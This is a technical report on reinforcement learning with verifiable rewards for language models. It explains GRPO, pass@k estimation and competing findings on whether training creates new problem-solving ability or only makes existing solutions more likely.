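# Self-distillation and new capabilities in language models trained by reinforcement learning

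## How models are trained on checkable problems, and what counts as solved

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, the program marks the attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make right answers more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's paper on training a family of open models. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly relied on a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how much people would like an answer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking function. For mathematics, the function in Tulu 3 extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one; for instruction-following tasks, it tests whether the reply obeys a constraint such as a word limit. It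 gives a correct answer 10 points and any other answer zero. For programming problems, the usual check is to run the model's code against a set of tests.

Models that go through this training solve problems they used to fail, and researchers disagree about why. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, normally drawing each token at random from a probability distribution, so its answers to the same question vary. It may solve an algebra problem in one attempt out of fifty. Training can make that rare solution the usual one, so that the model seems to have learned something new. In this report, the base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study, though it may already have had other kinds of training. A gain is called *redistribution* if the base model already solved the problem in some of its attempts. A *capability gain* is a later success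 on a problem that the base model failed in every attempt.

If training only redistributes probability among answers the base model can already give, the base model limits what training can achieve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the base model's success over many attempts as an upper bound, and measure how far a trained model falls short of it in a single attempt. Raising that bound would take a better base model or outside knowledge, such as solutions from a stronger model. If training can also produce new capabilities, a model might keep improving through its own practice, as programs for Go and Atari games did. Doubt that it can goes back at least to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek noted that reinforcement learning had improved its model's majority vote over several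 answers, but not the chance that at least one of them was right.

### One training step

DeepSeekMath also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now the most used RLVR algorithm. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it "a cornerstone for scaling reasoning capabilities". Any such algorithm needs a baseline, an estimate of how well the model usually does, to compare each attempt against. GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), computes the baseline with an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself, while GRPO computes it from the scores of the model's other answers to the same problem.

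Suppose the model writes eight separate answers to one problem, and the checker finds two of them correct. (Real groups are often larger: DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per problem.) The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. GRPO gives each answer a score, its advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

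Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update lowers the probability of a sound first step in a wrong answer and raises that of a pointless detour in a correct one.

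The scores depend on how rare success was. If only one of the eight answers had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65, compared with +0.38 for each correct answer if seven had been. So GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly, provided that they appear in the sample.

Under a clipping rule, once a token's probability has grown by a set fraction in a training round, usually 20%, raising it further earns no more credit in that round. The researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University who built the training system *DAPO* (2025) raised this upper limit because it restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. In their example, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while for a token at 0.9 the limit is above 1 and has no effect. Many versions of GRPO also include a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

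After the update, the model writes new answers and the cycle repeats. This is called *on-policy* learning because the answers come from the model in its current state, not from an earlier state or another model. In practice, this is often only approximately true. DAPO makes 16 small updates for each round of sampling, so the answers are slightly out of date by the last update.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and each answer's reward minus the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor, and every advantage comes out as 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problem then contributes nothing to the update, which is a sum of terms each multiplied by an advantage. An answer with a mistake only in its last line counts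 the same as gibberish. Giving wrong answers −1 instead of 0, as DAPO does, doesn't help, because the mean is then also −1 and the difference is still 0.

Such *all-failed groups* are normal for hard problems. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and even with 64 answers 53% contain none. A group in which every answer is correct also gives zero advantage, but the model has little left to learn from that problem. DAPO discards both kinds of group and draws more problems until the batch is full. Every group in the batch then contributes to the update, but the model learns nothing from the discarded problems. The other option is to keep sampling answers to the same problem until both a success and a failure appear. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of answers this takes as 1/(p(1 − p)) −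 1, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This is about 10 answers at p = 0.1 and about 100 at p = 0.01.

The model's chances of solving a problem can change even when every attempt in its group fails. A DAPO batch holds 512 problems, and the model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on the others can raise or lower its chances on this one. Under plain GRPO, a capability gain has to start either from training on other problems or from a lucky success in a later group.

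### When a problem counts as solved

Since answers vary, "can the model solve this?" needs a number of attempts attached. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over problems. For a single problem the formula takes two steps. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore

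$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Attempts are independent when the model answers the same prompt from scratch each time, but the results of test cases that check a single program are not. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) is largely about the error of treating those results as separate attempts.

Real success rates spread widely. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three short programming exercises on which OpenAI's early code model Codex succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The 0.9 was for adding one to every number in a list, and the 0.005 for undoing a cipher that rotates letters in groups of three. The formula turns rates like these into very different verdicts, depending on k:

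| Success rate p | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 17% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 8% | 72% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 2% | 23% |

In the row for p = 0.01, a researcher who draws 16 answers will most likely classify the problem as unsolved, while a colleague who draws 256 from the same model will almost certainly classify it as solved. If training later raises the success rate to 0.9, the first will record a capability gain and the second will record redistribution, and neither will have made a mistake. Much of the disagreement over where the gains come from depends on this choice of k.

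A run of failures therefore gives only an upper bound on p. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, calculate that if none of 256 answers is correct, p is below about 0.012 with 95% confidence. After 16 failures, the same calculation gives a bound of 0.17, so the model might still solve the problem about one time in six. No number of failures lowers the bound to zero. Kim and colleagues point out that a language model in theory gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so "cannot solve at all" has no literal meaning here. Yue and colleagues add that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

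Long before that point, a large k lets lucky guesses count as solutions. The checker for a mathematics problem usually tests only the final answer. Answers to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have p = 0.001 and, by the last row of the table, a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. To address this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rarest correct answers. They also tested models on programming problems, where code seldom passes every test by luck.

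Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from samples. Putting the observed share of correct answers into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead draw n answers, at least as many as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The pass@k estimate is one minus the share of possible selections of k answers, out of the n generated for a problem, that contain no correct answer. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is one half. The Codex evaluation used 200 answers per problem and values of k up to 100.

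Averaging over problems can also hide losses on individual problems. If a base model has success rates of 0.5 and 0.05 on a test's two problems, and training changes these to 1 and 0, average accuracy in one attempt rises from 27.5% to 50%. Pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%, because the model can no longer solve the harder problem. Single-attempt accuracy, which users notice, can therefore improve while the model becomes able to solve fewer problems, and only the whole curve from small k to large k shows both changes.

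How answers are drawn also changes p. *Sampling temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and raising it gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step, so it produces essentially the same answer each time. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100, since many attempts help only if they differ. A single greedy answer can make a model look weaker than it is, because a good solution may rank second among the model's possible answers.

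Somebody has already solved every mathematics problem in these training sets, since a checker that compares final answers needs the right answer in advance. GSM8K, one of the most common sets, consists of grade-school word problems. "Unsolved" therefore means unsolved by a particular model, at a given k and temperature. Cai and colleagues base their method on this definition, sorting problems by the number of attempts a particular model needs, from "Easy" (the first attempt succeeds) to "Beyond" (no success in 256), and sorting them again after each round of training. A "Beyond" problem for a model with 7 billion parameters may be routine for a larger one, so learning to solve it is a capability gain only for the smaller model.

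### Three uses of "self-distillation"

Distillation normally means training a student model to reproduce the output of a teacher model, which is usually larger. In self-distillation, the model is its own teacher. Researchers on RLVR use the term for three things, one of which is not a training method.

In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) use "self-distillation" for a count of outcomes. If a model's greedy answer to a problem is wrong before training but 3 of 16 sampled answers are right, and the greedy answer is right after training, the problem counts as self-distillation. If all 16 samples had been wrong, it would have counted as a capability gain. The training is ordinary GRPO, and "redistribution" is a plainer name for what the self-distillation count measures. Nath and colleagues set k, the number of answers sampled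 per problem before training, equal to the number GRPO samples per problem during training. The division between the two counts therefore roughly matches the division between problems the model can learn from in its first group of samples and problems where that whole group is wrong.

Kim and colleagues use "self-distillation" to mean rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), a procedure that competes with RLVR. The model answers each training problem many times, a program removes the wrong answers, and the model then learns to imitate the remaining ones word for word. From the group of eight with two correct answers, RFT would keep only those two. Unlike GRPO, it does not train the model against the wrong answers, and it gives each correct answer the same weight however rare it was. In its basic form, RFT also takes all its answers from the starting model. DeepSeekMath describes an online variant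 that keeps sampling from the model as it changes, which makes the method on-policy. Kim and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem from the base model and kept at most eight correct ones. They found that this method does not reproduce what RLVR achieves. Nath and colleagues found that self-distillation makes up most of what RLVR achieves, but this does not contradict Kim's result, because they were measuring how much of RLVR's improvement fits their own definition of the word, not testing RFT.

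The newest use of "self-distillation" involves extra information, which the literature calls privileged because the model will not have it when it works on its own. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) asked a model for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote one that includes n. The feedback was "Don't include n." Without generating a new answer, the software computes how probable each token of the original answer would have been if the feedback had been in the prompt. Most of the probabilities hardly move, and a few drop sharply around the mistake. The model then trains to match these revised probabilities without seeing the feedback. Each token gets its own advantage, whereas GRPO would have given the whole answer a single score. A token whose probability fell from 0.8 to 0.2 would get an advantage of log(0.2/0.8),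 or about −1.4, and its neighbours might get almost none.

*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) broadly defines privileged self-distillation as training a model to imitate the predictions it makes when given extra information. According to *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026), the model sees only the problem when it acts as the student, and typically also sees a verified solution when it acts as the teacher. Other versions use error messages, and for models that work with images the extra information is often visual. In the earlier methods that *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) surveys, the extra information was always either the true answer or something the researchers had checked against it.

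Unlike GRPO and RFT, privileged self-distillation can produce a training signal even when every attempt in a group fails, provided the environment returns more than a right-or-wrong result. If eight programs crash, for example, each error message can change the teacher's probabilities. When the environment reports only right or wrong, Hübotter and colleagues show the teacher a successful attempt from the same group, which isn't possible if every attempt failed.

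## The study that split the gains into old and new problems

In June 2025, Nath and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI tried to measure redistribution and capability gain separately at several model sizes. They found both at every size, and redistribution was always larger. Two months earlier, Yue and colleagues had attributed RLVR's gains to solutions that the base model could already produce.

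### How the count works

The count starts from one greedy answer to each test problem before reinforcement learning and one after it. Problems that go from wrong to right make up progress, and problems that go from right to wrong make up regression:

$$\text{net gain} = \text{progress} - \text{regression}$$

The net gain divided by the number of problems is the change in accuracy. Progress then splits according to whether any of the 16 answers sampled before training, at temperature 1, was correct:

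$$\text{progress} = \text{redistribution} + \text{capability gain}$$

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 problems correctly before training and 690 after. The rise of 90 might consist of 120 problems gained and 30 lost. If the earlier model had solved 85 of the 120 in at least one of its 16 samples, the split, which leaves out the 30 losses, is 85 old problems to 35 new ones.

A problem counts as a capability gain only if the base model fails it in all 17 attempts and the trained model solves it in its single greedy attempt. The test is therefore harder for the trained model. If training raises the success rate on a problem from zero to four in ten, the greedy answer may well still be wrong, and the problem then appears in neither count.

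### The experiment

Nath and colleagues used Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, at sizes of 0.5, 3, 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model for one pass over AMPS, a collection of mathematics exercises, to teach it the expected format for its reasoning and answer. Without this step, a model might fail a problem it can solve because the checker can't find its answer, and learning the format would then look like progress at solving problems.

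They then trained each model with GRPO for 256 steps. The training set held 514,234 problems: 450,000 in mathematics, 25,276 in programming and 38,958 in other science and engineering subjects. Each step used 1,024 problems, so a run used about 262,000, roughly half the set. They applied no penalty for drifting from the starting model and limited answers to 3,072 tokens.

The researchers tested the models every 16 steps on ten benchmarks. Six consist mainly of mathematics (GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench, AMC 2023 and the AIME of 2024 and 2025), three of programming (HumanEval, LeetCode and LiveCodeBench), and one, GPQA Diamond, of graduate-level science questions. For each problem they stored 100 greedy answers, which can differ slightly from run to run, and 100 answers sampled at temperature 1. In each of ten trials, they drew one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones from this store. They reported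 the average across trials with its standard error, which measures the variation from drawing different stored answers but not how much the result would change if someone trained the model again.

Nath and colleagues write that they set k to the number of answers GRPO samples per problem during training, but they list that number as 8 in their training settings and use k = 16 in their count. If the base model solves a problem once in 16 attempts, all eight of GRPO's sampled answers would be wrong about 60% of the time. Some of what they count as redistribution therefore involves problems hard enough that GRPO often has nothing to learn from.

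### What they found

Most of the progress at every size came from problems the base model had solved in at least one of its 16 samples. The 3B and 7B models gained the most from redistribution, and the 32B and 72B models gained less. Each model also learned to solve some problems on which all 16 samples had failed, and in relative terms the 0.5B model gained the most of these. (The discussion of the results refers to four model sizes, although the experiment had five.)

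The number of problems that each model got wrong before training shrinks with size. Each model then learned to solve about a quarter of its own:

| Model size | Greedy answer wrong before training | About a quarter of these |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3,195 | 800 |
| 3B | 2,150 | 540 |
| 7B | 1,913 | 480 |
| 32B | 1,617 | 400 |
| 72B | 1,532 | 380 |

The last column combines redistribution and capability gain. Larger models gained fewer problems mainly because they had failed fewer before training, and Nath and colleagues concluded that strong models need harder training problems to improve further. After training, each model still failed about three quarters of the problems it had failed before.

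The split between the two kinds of gain appears only as curves in a graph, so any figure has to be estimated from them. The revised paper of 20 June 2025 has no table of the split, and neither the summary that Nath and colleagues posted on Scale AI's website nor the abstract in the paper's NeurIPS listing gives the proportions. The paper describes redistribution as the majority of progress, which could mean 55% or 95%. At 55%, the 72B model's gains would include about 170 problems that it had failed in all 16 samples, compared with about 20 at 95%.

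### What "new" and "self-distillation" mean here

Nath and colleagues found that most problems the model newly gets right on the first try are ones it could already get right in 16 tries. They write in the abstract that "learning to solve new problems is primarily driven through self-distillation," where "new" has to mean that the model's one greedy answer was wrong before training. The sentence is easy to misread because the one just before it defines capability gain as learning to solve new problems that the model could not solve "even at high k". Read together, the two sentences suggest that a model uses its own correct answers to reach problems it had never solved. Nath and colleagues can't have measured this, because the self-distillation count by definition excludes any problem with no correct answer among the 16 samples.

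"Self-distillation" here also refers only to an outcome. If someone trained the same model on a textbook instead, and it went from solving a problem in 2 of 16 samples to solving it every time, the gain would count as self-distillation, even though the model had learned from somebody else's explanations. The gain would also count if the two early successes had been guesses and the model had since learned a proper method. Nath and colleagues interpret their result to mean that training mainly moves probability between answers the model could already give. They may be right, but the count doesn't compare the reasoning in the answers before and after training.

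The counts also come from test benchmarks. Unless the training data contained copies of the test problems, GRPO never rewarded a correct answer to any of them, so whatever made those answers more likely must have carried over from other problems. Training a model to imitate its own correct answers also does not necessarily have the same effect as RLVR. When Kim and colleagues tried it on a 1.5B model, accuracy rose from 62.6% to 63.4%, compared with 74.8% after RLVR.

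### Failing 16 times by chance

A problem on which the base model succeeds about 4% of the time has an even chance of producing a correct answer in 16 attempts. The dividing line between the two counts therefore lies at a success rate of around 4%, but it is a blurred line. The table gives the probability that every attempt fails:

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 100 attempts | 256 attempts |
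|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If training raised the success rate on each of 100 problems from 2% to 100%, about 72 of them would count as capability gains and 28 as redistribution, even though all 100 had improved equally. Repeating the trial ten times gives a steadier estimate of the 72 but doesn't remove the error. Counting all 100 stored answers for each problem would have cut the figure to about 13.

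*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning. Its pass@k on OlympiadBench was 61.4% at k = 16 and 78.5% at k = 256, so about 44% of the problems that 16 attempts would leave unsolved were solved within 256. On MATH-500 the share was about 59%. Some of those late successes will have been lucky guesses, and the model is more specialised than the ones Nath and colleagues used, but the pool of rarely solved problems is clearly large.

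Taking more samples from the base model can move a problem from capability gain to redistribution, but never the other way. Chance failures by the base model therefore can't explain why redistribution came out larger, and a higher k would have made it larger still. They could explain part of the capability gain, but it is hard to judge how much without a table of the proportions.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues offer a test for this. Suppose a model fails a problem in all 256 attempts before training and solves it in a few of 256 attempts after. If the success rate hadn't changed, each correct answer would have been equally likely to fall in either batch. A single success would then land in the later batch half the time, so it is weak evidence of learning. Five successes would all land there only about 3% of the time. Nath and colleagues scored a single greedy answer after training, which is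 too little data for such a test.

Another remedy is to subtract the losses, as *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) does. It counts the problems that the trained model solves but its starting model failed in all eight tries, then subtracts the number that the starting model solves but the trained model failed in all eight. Luck raises both counts, so much of it cancels.

Giving both models 16 attempts also treats them alike. Nath and colleagues did this in a second experiment in the same paper, which compared their hint-giving algorithm, Guide, with plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Plain GRPO raised average pass@1 across seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.4% to 49.3%, and average pass@16 from 58.1% to 67.1%. Pass@16 would not have changed if training had only helped the model solve on its first attempt problems it could already solve within 16. But these averages give the 30 AIME problems from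 a single year as much weight as a far larger benchmark. When every problem counts equally, pass@16 rose only from 78.3% to 81.4%.

Even this gain depends on how the researchers tested the base model. On OlympiadBench, Nath and colleagues measured a pass@16 of 52.1% before training and 61.3% after it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues got 61.4% from the same base model without further training. They sampled at temperature 0.6 instead of 1 and accepted an answer if any of its boxed expressions was correct. They found that this scoring rule raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. The choice of temperature and scoring rule can therefore change the score as much as training does, and if it lowers the base model's score, the gain from training will look larger.

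### Succeeding by guessing

Guessing distorts the count in the opposite direction. Each GPQA question has four options, so a model that picks at random is right a quarter of the time, and the chance that at least one of 16 guesses is right is

$$1 - 0.75^{16} \approx 0.99$$

If such a model then learns enough chemistry to answer a question it could only guess at before, the count will almost always classify that gain as redistribution. Real models don't guess evenly. One that strongly prefers a wrong option might choose the right one only 5% of the time, and would fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time. Still, the count can show very little capability gain on GPQA.

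Lucky guesses probably have only a modest effect on the overall result. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so even if the 72B model had failed them all, they would make up only 13% of its 1,532 unsolved problems. The AIME has a thousand possible answers, so 16 random guesses would include the right one less than 2% of the time, and code seldom passes its tests by luck. *Beyond Pass@k* describes an intermediate case, a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values, so 16 random picks from those values would include the right one about 42% of the time.

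The researchers behind *Beyond Pass@k*, at the security company Bitdefender, propose a measure that makes guessing less of a problem. *Cover@τ* is the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. With τ above 0.25, pure guessing on a four-option test no longer earns credit, given enough attempts. They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights

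$$k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$$

At k = 16, the weight is 16 at τ = 0 but only about 0.2 at τ = 0.25, so pass@16 depends almost entirely on whether a model succeeds occasionally rather than on whether it does better than guessing.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on five kinds of mathematics problem and tested it on variants that differed from the training problems. The share of these variants it solved at least 20% of the time rose from 14.9% to 22.7%, and the share it solved at least 80% of the time rose from 1.1% to 12.0%. Counting a problem as "already reachable" after one success in 16 attempts would classify much of the second gain as redistribution, even where the model went from solving a problem occasionally by luck to solving it reliably.

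### "Effective" and "absolute" capability gain

Nath and colleagues were aware that their result depends on k, and in an appendix they define two versions of capability gain. *Effective* capability gain sets k to the number of answers per problem in training. *Absolute* capability gain sets k much more ambitiously, at the point where the pass@k curve flattens out. Formally, it uses the smallest k for which

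$$\frac{\text{pass@}k - \text{pass@}(k-1)}{\text{pass@}(k-1)} < \varepsilon$$

where ε is a small threshold that the researcher chooses. The published split uses k = 16, so it is meant as a measure of effective gain, despite the mismatch with the 8 answers per problem in the training settings. Nath and colleagues did not report a split for absolute gain, and their claim that models learned problems they could not solve "even at high k" rests on 16 attempts.

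The absolute version might not have been much stricter. The rule depends on how much one more attempt adds, which soon becomes very little even when many more attempts would solve many more problems. In the OlympiadBench results from Chen, Zheng and colleagues, the base model's pass@k rises from 61.4% at 16 attempts to 66.5% at 32, or about 0.3 percentage points per attempt. With ε at 1%, the rule would stop by 32 attempts, although the model solved another 12% of the problems by 256.

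When successes are rarer, the rule can stop far too early. If every problem had a success rate of 0.001 and ε were 1%, the rule would stop at 97 attempts, when the model had solved about 9% of the problems. The rest would count as beyond the model's reach, although it was just as likely to solve each of them. A smaller ε would delay the stop, but the answer would then depend on ε as it previously depended on k.

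Other researchers prefer to sample more. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a capability as absent only if the model fails "despite exhaustive sampling". Available compute limits how many samples researchers can take. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) calculates that after 8,192 failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as about 0.00037, at 95% confidence. This bound is inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so halving it would take more than 16,000 failures in a row on every problem.

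## The view that training only makes existing solutions more likely

Yue and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gave both the base model and the trained model up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, compared with the 16 that Nath and colleagues gave the base model. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, while the number of problems it can solve at all stays the same or shrinks. If they are right, all or nearly all of RLVR's gains come from "self-distillation" in Nath and colleagues' sense. The study came out in April 2025 and was later a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

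### Where the curves cross

Most of the trained models in the comparison were already public. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B with versions of each that the SimpleRLZoo project had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. They also included Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which had strong AIME scores, as well as two programming models and a 7B model that answers mathematics questions about pictures. The value of k went up to 128 on most of the mathematics benchmarks and to 1,024 on the small AIME and AMC sets.

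With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher than their base models. Oat-Zero and DAPO led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative questions, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. The base models also overtook the trained models on programming problems and problems involving pictures.

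Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. They kept 821 other problems for testing:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
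| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training more than quadrupled the model's single-attempt accuracy on its own 2,000 practice problems. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the model solved about 58 fewer of them than it had before training.

The pattern has exceptions, some of them in the same study. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms after a shorter period of training. On the Omni-MATH test problems, three of the six trained models had a pass@256 slightly above the base model's 69.1% (the best reached 69.7%). On MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, all six scored above the base model, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. These differences are tiny, and the base model already solved 96% of MATH500, which left little room to improve. Still, they show that the crossing is common but not universal at k = 256.

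Trained models give less varied answers, which by itself would hurt them when they have many attempts. To see how much this mattered, Yue and colleagues raised the trained models' sampling temperature until their output was as varied as the base models'. This helped a little, but the base models stayed ahead. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little, but the base models still did better.

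Distillation from a stronger model gave a different result. DeepSeek had trained a 7B Qwen model on answers written by its much larger model R1, and the distilled model had a pass@k well above its base model's at every k tested. So comparing pass@k can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

### Which problems, and which answers

The curves are averages, so gains and losses on individual problems can cancel out. Yue and colleagues therefore listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On about 50 consecutive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20. The trained model missed four that the starting model solved, and solved one that the starting model missed.

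Another model's developers, the AceReason-Nemotron team, had reported four AIME problems that the model solved after training but that its starting model had failed in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the starting model, it solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. Raising k from 64 to 5,120 therefore changes the classification of all four problems from capability gains to redistribution.

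Some of these late successes could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts at each, and for 24 of them at least one answer contained valid reasoning. The same was true of 23 out of 25 for the trained model. On AIME, they first removed problems that the model could guess without working out. Of the hardest problems each model solved, 5 of 6 had a sound derivation for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model, excluding a seventh base-model problem that they judged ambiguous. These samples are small, but they show no sign that guessing helped the base model more than the trained model.

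Another test asks whether the base model would have written the trained model's answers. It uses *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

Here T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability the model gives to token t, given the tokens before it. Yue and colleagues sampled 16 answers from each model for each of two AIME problems. The trained model's answers were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own most predictable answers.

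Two problems is a small sample, but a later study of 500 problems by two Harvard researchers, described below, also found that GRPO's answers cluster where the base model's probabilities are highest. A more serious weakness is that perplexity averages over every token. Suppose a 1,000-token answer is routine except for one decisive idea, to which the base model gives a probability of one in a thousand. That idea raises the perplexity by only 0.7%. The test shows that trained models write the kind of text their base models write, but it can't rule out that their success depends on a rare step.

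### Finishing, reliability and reach

*What Outcome RL Buys*, which the independent researcher Shan Yang posted in October 2026, looks for such steps directly. It compares 20 published models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from. The starting models were all "thinking" models, which write long reasoning before they answer. They had mostly learned to do this by distillation. Each model wrote eight answers to each physics and mathematics problem.

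Long answers raise an issue that pass@k hides. Every test has a token limit, and an answer that hits the limit before reaching a conclusion scores zero, however good it was. Training can therefore raise a score just by teaching the model to finish in time. A model's accuracy is the share of answers it finishes multiplied by the share of finished answers that are correct, so Yang splits a change in accuracy as follows:

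- *Finishing* is the change in the share of answers finished, multiplied by the trained model's accuracy on finished answers.
- *Reliability* is the change in accuracy on finished answers, multiplied by the share the starting model finished.
- *Reach* is the net capability gain described earlier, measured in accuracy and counting a problem as failed only if the model finished all eight answers.

Yang first sets aside the problems that the starting model finished and got wrong every time, then calculates finishing and reliability on the rest, so the three parts add up to the total change.

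Nvidia's ProRL v2 shows how much the limit can matter. At 8,000 tokens its starting model finished 45% of its physics answers, and the trained model finished 99%. Accuracy rose by 17.8 points, with finishing contributing 20.3, reliability −2.6 and reach nothing. (Reliability looks worse than it was, because the newly finished problems were harder. On problems both models finished, it rose by 2.3 points.)

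Across the models tested at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. The starting models could often match the trained models when given a higher limit. On one set of problems where the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models scored 80% with 64,000 tokens. Sixteen of the 20 models had trained with a limit their starting model rarely hit. Measured at that limit, their physics gains came almost entirely from reliability, which added 3.2 points on average, while finishing added 0.2. Reach averaged 0.3 points across all 20 models and was at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four test sets.

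The net figure could be small even if training produced real capability gains, because losses could cancel them out. Yang therefore checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The starting model got 56 more attempts at each of 121 cases and solved 87 of them. In another 22, the difference between the models disappeared when both wrote new answers, and in nine the models differed only in the form of the answer, such as giving an option letter. This left three of the 121. Reading the other 23 cases, without further sampling, turned up two more, so 5 of the 144 (3.5%) still counted as gains after these checks.

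Yang also tested whether the trained models had used a step that was new to them. Language models compared successful answers from trained models with failed answers from starting models, without labels showing which was which, and listed steps found in only one of the two. They listed 80 such steps in the trained models' answers and 71 in the starting models' failed ones, so an extra step alone is weak evidence that the step was new to the model. In a random sample of 50 pairs, Yang could judge 26 of the claims about trained models and upheld 10. Nine of those 10 steps also appeared in the starting model's other answers to the same problem. A later check of cases that the search had missed brought the count for physics to 9 of 11.

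This is direct evidence that new steps are rare, but it rests on about a dozen steps and one human reader. Language models did the searching, and no human confirmed what they found.

The definition of reach also excludes some problems that the starting model never solved. If the starting model ran out of tokens in even one of its eight attempts at such a problem, a later success counts as finishing or reliability. These problems account for about a tenth of the gain in models whose starting model rarely hit the limit. When Yang gave those starting models 64,000 tokens, they solved only 8% of the problems in this group that training had made solvable. Counting the whole group as unsolved by the starting model would raise reach to at most 1.9 points for these models and to 6.7 points for ProRL v2. Reach would still be a small part of most gains.

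### How training can lose solutions

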